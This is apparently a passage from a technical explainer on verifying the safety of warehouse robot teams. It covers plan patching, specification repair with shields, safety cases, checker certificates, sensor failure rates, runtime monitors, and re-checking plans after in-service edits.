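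The robot logs what each action actually did. When an action's recent failures reach a threshold, four in this example, a program replaces the action's description. It weights each recorded outcome, counting more recent failures more heavily, and chooses the outcome with the highest total. An automated planner then looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the original effect. Here it finds "move from 0 to 1, then from 3 to 1", which works because the first action now ends at waypoint 3.

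Stringer and colleagues tested the method with five waypoints and a faulty action that ended at waypoint 2. When each extra route had a 10 per cent chance of being available, the method patched the plan in 3 of 10 runs. When the chance was 50 per cent, it patched the plan in 9 of 10.

A patched plan still needs a safety check. In one run, the robot could reach waypoint 1 only by going through waypoints 2 and 3, and it then had to visit both again on its normal route. If another robot had been using waypoint 3 between the scheduled visits, the patch could have caused a collision. Patches can also have side effects that stop a later action from working.

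Stringer and colleagues propose verifying the patched plans but have not yet done so. Their programming language, Gwendolen, has its own model checker, but they say it is typically very slow, so they suggest running it when the robot has nothing else to do. Alternatively, a designer could verify the original plan with each action replaced by any sequence of actions up to a certain length. This would cover every patch up to that length in advance, but the search would probably become unwieldy and would include many outcomes that can never occur.

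The method's failure threshold makes sense for getting the job done but is risky for safety. The robot repeats an action until it has failed several times, but the old check no longer matches the robot's behaviour once the action has ended in the wrong place. If a wrong ending could put two robots in the same place, one failure should be enough to suspend the action.

The other problem is that the new description keeps only one outcome. In a second example, the robot twice ended at waypoint 3 and then, as debris piled up, twice returned to waypoint 0. The recent failures have more weight, so the new description has the robot staying at waypoint 0. That is reasonable for planning a route, but a safety check based on it would miss the possibility of the robot reaching waypoint 3, which the log shows can happen. The checker should consider every outcome in the log, and preferably the original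 one too.

### When a system repairs its own specification

In these examples, the plan changes but the safety rule stays the same. Some systems can change the rule as well. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, work with specifications that have two parts. The assumptions describe how the environment behaves, and the guarantees describe what the system must do as long as the assumptions hold. (GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic for which a program can construct controllers reasonably quickly.)

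One example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, but it must be off after a sensor detects methane, because running it might cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other, and no controller can satisfy both.

When a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, the system pauses and repairs the specification:

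1. It weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
2. It checks whether any controller can still satisfy the guarantees.
3. If none can, it finds a way in which the environment could force a violation, and uses this to weaken the guarantees until some controller can satisfy them.
4. It builds a new shield, a program that overrides any action that would break the repaired specification.

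In the mine, the repaired specification requires pumping only if the water is high and there is no methane. In simulated tests where high water and methane could occur together, a learning agent with this adaptive shield always obeyed the repaired guarantees, while an agent with a fixed shield for both original guarantees never did. In a second test, based on the video game Seaquest, a submarine began using oxygen at twice the rate assumed in the specification. The repair removed two requirements to rescue divers and kept the rule that oxygen must never run out. The agent then obeyed the oxygen rule in every evaluation, while an agent with the old shield broke it every time.

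Weakening a guarantee can make a dangerous controller pass, whereas weakening an assumption can't, because the controller must then handle more situations. The mine tests measured success against the repaired guarantees, so a perfect score there means that the agent obeyed these weaker guarantees, not necessarily the original ones.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification allows for what happened, that some controller can satisfy it, and that its assumptions and guarantees are no stronger than before. None of these conditions distinguishes a safety rule from a goal. Their search tries small changes before large ones and reaches an empty guarantee only when every less drastic repair has failed, but even a small change to a formula can have large effects in the world.

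In the mine, weakening either guarantee would have removed the contradiction. The repair weakened the pumping rule because Georgescu and colleagues judged pumping in methane more dangerous than letting the water rise. Someone might judge differently if there were miners below the water line.

The same problem can occur in the aisle. Suppose its specification assumes that a robot leaves the aisle within ten steps, and guarantees both mutual exclusion and that a WAITING robot eventually gets in. If A breaks down INSIDE, the assumption fails, and B can get in only by sharing the aisle with A. A repair program could drop the guarantee that B eventually gets in, or it could allow two robots in the aisle when one of them isn't moving. Both repairs make the specification achievable, and the second also allows the work to be finished.

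The designer therefore has to mark some rules as fixed and allow the repair program to weaken only the others. AMAR similarly keeps certain rules in force in every mode and has engineers write the exceptions in advance. In *Natural-Language to Nav2*, an event can open a zone that is normally closed to the robots, but they must still avoid obstacles their sensors detect and obey any restriction the operator has marked as impossible to override.

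Marking a rule as fixed doesn't ensure that the system can always obey it. If the submarine were too deep to surface on its remaining oxygen, every repair that kept the oxygen rule would fail. The program should then leave the rule unchanged, report that it has found no acceptable repair, and switch to an emergency procedure prepared in advance. For the aisle, the procedure could stop every robot still moving and call somebody to tow A out.

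## What does a passed check contribute to the case that a robot team is safe?

A passed check shows that no run of a model reaches (INSIDE, INSIDE), but not that two real robots in a warehouse won't collide. To argue from the model to the real robots, safety engineers use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) describe a common way to draw one, the Goal Structuring Notation, in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*. Engineers use it to break a top-level claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, and to record their assumptions.

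### A safety case for the aisle

The top-level claim is that no two robots collide in the aisle under the original plans in one warehouse. It depends on six smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does the plan check support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robots can't collide in the aisle if at most one is INSIDE | Hazard analysis, measurements of the robots and the aisle | no |
| No run of the joint plan puts two robots INSIDE | The search of the joint states | yes |
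| The checker's answer is correct | A proof that a separate program can check | no |
| The model includes everything the robots can do | Simulation, field trials, monitoring | no |
| Each robot knows whether it may enter | Measured error rates of sensors and messages | no |
| Each robot's controller carries out its plan | Tests, monitoring, proofs about the controller | no |

The plan check supports only one claim in the safety case, but supports it completely because it covers every run. The other claims rest at least partly on measurement and judgement. If any of them is false, the robots may collide even though the check was correct.

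The claim about the invariant is easy to overlook. A designer can draw the region wrongly or mistranslate the rule from English, and even a correctly written rule may not cover every danger. In the aisle example, both plans allow the two robots to be WAITING at the entrance at the same time, and a robot coming out has to get past any robot queueing there. Mutual exclusion inside the aisle doesn't prevent a collision at the entrance. A hazard analysis, which lists the ways a system could cause harm, should reveal this and lead to a separate rule for the entrance.

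### Can the checker be wrong?

A bug in the checker could make it report SAFE for an unsafe plan. If the checker also supplies a proof, a second program can check the proof and catch the error. The organisers of a long-running competition for hardware model checkers first made such proofs compulsory in 2024, as Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*. Each program had to supply a counterexample for every circuit it called unsafe, and a certificate containing an inductive invariant for every circuit it called safe.

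The winner, ric3, solved 248 of the 319 problems, and validating all its certificates added 34 per cent to its total time. Validation added between 2 and 66 per cent for the other entrants. Even with validation, ric3 outperformed abc, a leading checker that produces no certificates. The problems came from chips and software rather than robots, but an engineer can encode any finite joint plan as a circuit of this kind.

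These certificates cover invariants and other safety properties, but not the test that the team can always still get a robot INSIDE, because that test concerns which runs remain possible. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) presents a checker for this wider class of properties. It suits a robot with a small computer that sends its plan to a powerful server and needs a way to check the answer.

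The server sends a log of its calculation. The robot's computer then treats the logical formulas in the log as polynomials, so that "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and asks the server for their values at random points. A false step in the log would pass this check only by a rare coincidence. In the experiments, the probability of accepting a wrong answer was at most 2.54 × 10⁻⁷, and the program asking for the values took at most 3.6 seconds. However, iSMC took on average 5.84 times as long as NuSMV, an established checker.

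A certificate applies only to the file that the checker read, so the robot should confirm that the plan it loads matches that file. For the original aisle plans, doubts about the checker are probably the smallest gap in the safety case, since a person can check all eight reachable states by hand.

### How a faulty signal turns a proof into a failure rate

Suppose a sensor tells each WAITING robot whether the aisle is free. The plans have passed their check, but the sensor occasionally reports that an occupied aisle is free. To estimate how often this lets a second robot in, assume that:

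- the sensor makes this mistake in one of every 100,000 readings of an occupied aisle, and the mistakes are independent;
- a robot finds the aisle occupied 50 times a day, and takes 20 readings each time before the other robot leaves;
- a WAITING robot enters as soon as a reading says the aisle is free;
- everything else works perfectly, and no other device would stop the robot.

If q is the error rate and n is the number of readings, the probability of a wrong entry during one wait is

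1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ nq = 20 × 0.00001 = 0.0002.

With 50 waits a day, this gives one wrong entry every 100 days on average. The invariant still holds in every run of the model, because the model has no move in which a robot misreads the sensor and enters an occupied aisle.

A second sensor greatly reduces wrong entries if its errors are independent of the first one's. If a robot enters only when both sensors report a free aisle, the error rate per reading falls to q², and wrong entries fall to about one in 27,000 years. But dust or a power fault could affect both sensors. If shared causes like these make the second sensor wrong in just 1 per cent of the cases where the first is wrong, a wrong entry happens about once every 27 years. That may still be acceptable, but it is a thousand times as often as with independent errors.

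If an engineer adds the misreading to the model, an ordinary model checker reports only that a collision is possible, but a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can calculate how likely it is. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) requires the probability that two robots on a grid share a cell within K steps to be below a threshold θ. Somebody has to decide what threshold is acceptable, because no checker can determine that.

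*Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems* (Giampapa, 2013) describes using PRISM to analyse teams of mine-clearing robots. In one strategy, each robot cleared its own area. In another, the robots followed a leader that did all the clearing, and a follower took over if an explosion disabled the leader. In the analysis, the ability to detect mines contributed more to success than the ability to defuse them. The probability of success was highest with five robots and almost as high with three.

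The results depend on the probabilities people put into the model. Giampapa's project also measured how individual robots performed. Knowing where the robot was mattered more to overall performance than the quality of its mine sensor. A moving robot's estimate of its position lagged behind its real position, and in another test a communication failure caused a position error. With the same lag, a warehouse robot that has just entered the aisle could still appear to be WAITING.

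### Comparing the model with real robots

Simulation and field trials can reveal behaviour that the model leaves out. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested five robots that carry items in a cloakroom. Only one robot at a time may enter the buffer zone around the fire exit, which is another case of mutual exclusion. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one and 5 with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also used the simulation data to build models for PRISM.

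Robots broke the fire-exit rules in both simulations and physical trials, but the extent differed considerably. In the detailed simulator, more than one robot was in the buffer zone for an average of 11 seconds per trial. With real robots running the same control code, the average was 44 seconds. Five physical trials are too few for a precise estimate, particularly since the robots wander at random. The tracking cameras also lost track of some robots, in one case for almost 23 seconds.

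These trials show that a violation rate from a good simulator can be wrong by a factor of four, so an engineer who used such a rate in the aisle's safety case would need a wide margin. They don't show a verified plan failing, because the cloakroom robots had nothing like the aisle's entry rules.

Trials also need a reliable way to recognise failure. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots, cites a benchmark on which thirteen detectors judged whether a robot had succeeded at handling an object. All the detectors were based on models that interpret images and text. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. Tracking robots with external cameras, as in the cloakroom, is a better way to judge collisions.

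### Runtime monitors as evidence

Trials cover only the situations arranged for them, whereas a runtime monitor can compare the robots' behaviour with the model throughout their work. It can also measure how often a proof applies. Ishii (2026) did this for Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles, in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*.

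Ishii first proved properties of a simplified vehicle that steers towards a target point. If certain conditions hold at the start and at every control step, the vehicle stays within a narrow corridor, and its speed is within the required range whenever it is close to the target. Ishii also proved that some sequence of commands gets the vehicle to the target. Ishii then ran the real control software on 163 routes in two simulators and divided the recordings from each simulator into about 2,000 to 2,800 stretches. The table shows the results with a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed.

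| Outcome | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions held, vehicle reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions held, vehicle missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Starting condition failed | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Later condition failed, vehicle reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Later condition failed, vehicle missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

When all the conditions held, the vehicle always reached its target, which supports the model. But at least one condition failed in about 16 per cent of the stretches in one simulator and 23 per cent in the other, so the proof didn't apply to them. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the proof applied to only 64 per cent of the stretches in the first simulator and 44 per cent in the second. A safety case that cited the proof without these figures would greatly overstate the protection it gives.

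Ishii's monitor examined recordings, though Ishii considers it fast enough to run live. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a monitor that can check each event as it happens, and tests it on a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear store. The monitor reuses the model from the design stage and raises an alarm at the first event the model doesn't allow. It also searches the model for what can still happen. After the rover detected dangerous radiation, the monitor ruled out mission success two events before the rover reported aborting the mission.

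Over 27 runs, the monitor took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event. But prediction becomes slow with larger models. For a densely connected model with 200 states, it took about 0.7 seconds per event, after more than six minutes of preparation. Comparing events with the model, without prediction, still took less than a millisecond.

In the aisle, such a monitor would detect a wrong entry only as the second robot drove in. Prediction wouldn't help, because it assumes that the robots will keep obeying the model. The monitor is therefore more useful for gathering evidence than for providing protection. A long period without alarms supports the claim that the model fits the robots, and an alarm shows that somebody needs to re-examine that claim.

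Some discrepancies need a statistical test. If the safety case assumes one sensor mistake per 100,000 readings, a single mistake doesn't contradict it, but ten in a week probably do. A monitor that repeats an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes monitors that avoid this problem. If the model is correct, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, such as 5 per cent, however often the monitor checks the data.

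Monitors can have bugs too. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people, with machine-checked proofs that it always chooses the least restrictive action its safety policy allows. These proofs still assume that the monitor receives accurate information. *Safe-ROS* (2025) presents a verified safety layer that stops an inspection robot when it gets too close to an obstacle. According to the paper, a full safety argument would also have to define safe states, recovery procedures and tolerance of faults.

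### When the plans change in service

A safety case for one approved pair of plans no longer applies once a robot edits its plan. If a team makes 20 edits a day, nobody can write and review a new case for each. The claim must therefore be that the robots only run plans that have passed a current check. The evidence must show that the re-verification procedure works and starts whenever it should, and that the team stays safe when a check fails or runs out of time.

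Keeping the evidence up to date is a practical problem even for systems that change slowly. Yan and colleagues point out that existing tools often don't rerun the verification when a system changes, so a safety case can cite results for an older version. In their approach, engineers write requirements in restricted English, and templates turn these into formal properties. Other programs then run the right checkers and put the results into the safety case. One of their test cases is a robot that removes screws and adapts when it finds a new type of screw. The update can be fully automatic unless the requirements change.

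*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case that also responds to monitors. When a monitor finds that an assumption has failed, a program reopens the claims that depend on it. Engineers then decide which claims still hold and plan new evidence for the rest, taking into account the cost and how critical each claim is.

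Only the design-time part has been built so far. The software runs PRISM again and rewrites the argument whenever someone saves the file of properties. In a robot team, the properties may stay the same for years while the plans change every hour, so saving a plan would also have to trigger the check.

The procedure for the aisle could have these triggers and fallbacks:

| Trigger | Check | Fallback if it fails or runs out of time |
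|---|---|---|
| An edit adds a move or widens a condition | Check the joint plan before any robot loads the edit | Keep the old plans |
| A robot joins, breaks down or returns | Check the plans of the new team, and the changeover | Let no robot enter the aisle |
| A monitor finds behaviour outside the model | Correct the model and check the current plans again | Let no robot enter the aisle |
| Somebody changes a rule, sensor or region | Review the affected claims, then check again | Let no robot enter the aisle |

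Deletions can't break mutual exclusion, but they still need a progress check.

Keeping the old plans is a safe fallback only while their assumptions hold. If the sensor has failed, the old plans are as dangerous as the new ones, so the team needs a fallback that doesn't rely on the sensor. Closing the aisle to new robots works if at most one robot is INSIDE, because that robot can leave. If two robots are already INSIDE, both should stop, since telling them to leave could cause a collision.

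The planner must not be able to override the fallback. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a monitor checks the safety conditions before and after every robot action. After any violation, it halts the robot and rejects all later actions, whatever the planner requests.

The fallback also has to happen in time. For each monitored assumption, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying the signal, the alarm threshold, the response, its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the problem. For the aisle sensor, the deadline is the last moment when the second robot can still stop before the entrance. The paper adds that monitors can fail because of outdated information or too many alerts, and that critical protection on the robot itself must keep working if a remote service fails.

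Engineers can test the procedure by giving it edits they know are unsafe, such as the wider rule for B and the shortcut for A. They also need to consider how many edits the team makes. If one edit in 10,000 is unsafe but passes, perhaps because somebody mistranslated a rule, a team that makes 20 edits a day puts an unsafe plan into service about once every 500 days.

### What the standards cover

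The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. According to ISO (2025), Part 1 covers safe design, measures to reduce risk, and information for users. It treats a robot as an incomplete machine, and it doesn't apply to robots made before the current edition came out in February 2025. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes Part 1 as guidance on the design, manufacture, remanufacture and rebuilding of robots. Part 2 covers the design and integration of whole robot applications, with an emphasis on risk assessment.

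A new joint plan can change the risks of the whole application without changing any robot's hardware, so it seems to belong with the risk assessment in Part 2. If that assessment assumed that a robot always queues before it enters the aisle, the shortcut for A would make the assessment out of date.

Two other standards are relevant to teams like this one. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which include many warehouse vehicles, and UL 4600 uses a safety case to evaluate autonomous products.

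Nuclear regulators have addressed changes after deployment more directly. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues discuss principles for artificial intelligence that the Canadian, British and American regulators published together. The regulators call for assurance throughout a system's life, including verification during design, monitoring in operation and attention to later adaptation. They also expect the safety documentation to develop along with the system. A robot team that rewrites its plans would need a procedure like the one above to meet these expectations.

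### How much does proof add to testing?

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues argue that model checking catches failures caused by unusual combinations of timing, which tests tend to miss. Under the wider aisle rule, for example, the robots collide only if both enter in the same step.

If this happens once every 200 days on average, a 30-day trial has an 86 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. The warehouse would have to run for about 600 days without such a collision to give 95 per cent confidence that these collisions are rarer than once in 200 days. A model checker finds the fault almost immediately and can be rerun after every edit.

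Sceptics reply that the proof covers only a model of the system. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) notes that formal verification traditionally assumes that the model faithfully represents the real system, and that a model learned from data, especially simulated data, may not do so. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that runtime monitoring arose partly because complex systems have too many states for full model checking. Monitoring scales much better, but its guarantees are weaker.

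Giampapa says test results from arenas and the field are not enough without an argument that makes their assumptions and limits clear. Giampapa also considers ordinary model checking poorly suited to robots, because chance affects both what they do and whether they succeed, so an estimate of likelihood is more useful than a yes-or-no answer.

The aisle figures suggest that the value of a proof depends on the rest of the safety case. With one sensor, a robot wrongly enters an occupied aisle about once every 100 days. Proving the plans safe removes a fault that would cause a collision every 200 days, but the sensor problem remains and is twice as frequent, so the warehouse should fix the sensor first. With a second sensor, wrong entries fall to one every 27 years, even if both sensors are sometimes wrong at the same time. A flaw in the plan would then be by far the greater danger, and the proof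 would be much more valuable.

Results from either approach can also reveal errors in the other. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) combines formal verification in PRISM with simulation and physical experiments. If PRISM predicts one wrong entry in 100 days and three occur in the warehouse in a week, the model is probably missing something. If the trials find no collisions but the checker returns a counterexample, engineers can recreate that run on the real robots.

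Combining model checking of the program, runtime verification and simulation hasn't settled what counts as enough evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several robot projects by their methods and remaining problems. The nuclear inspection project used all three methods, but how to demonstrate acceptable assurance for an autonomous robot in a nuclear setting is still an open problem.
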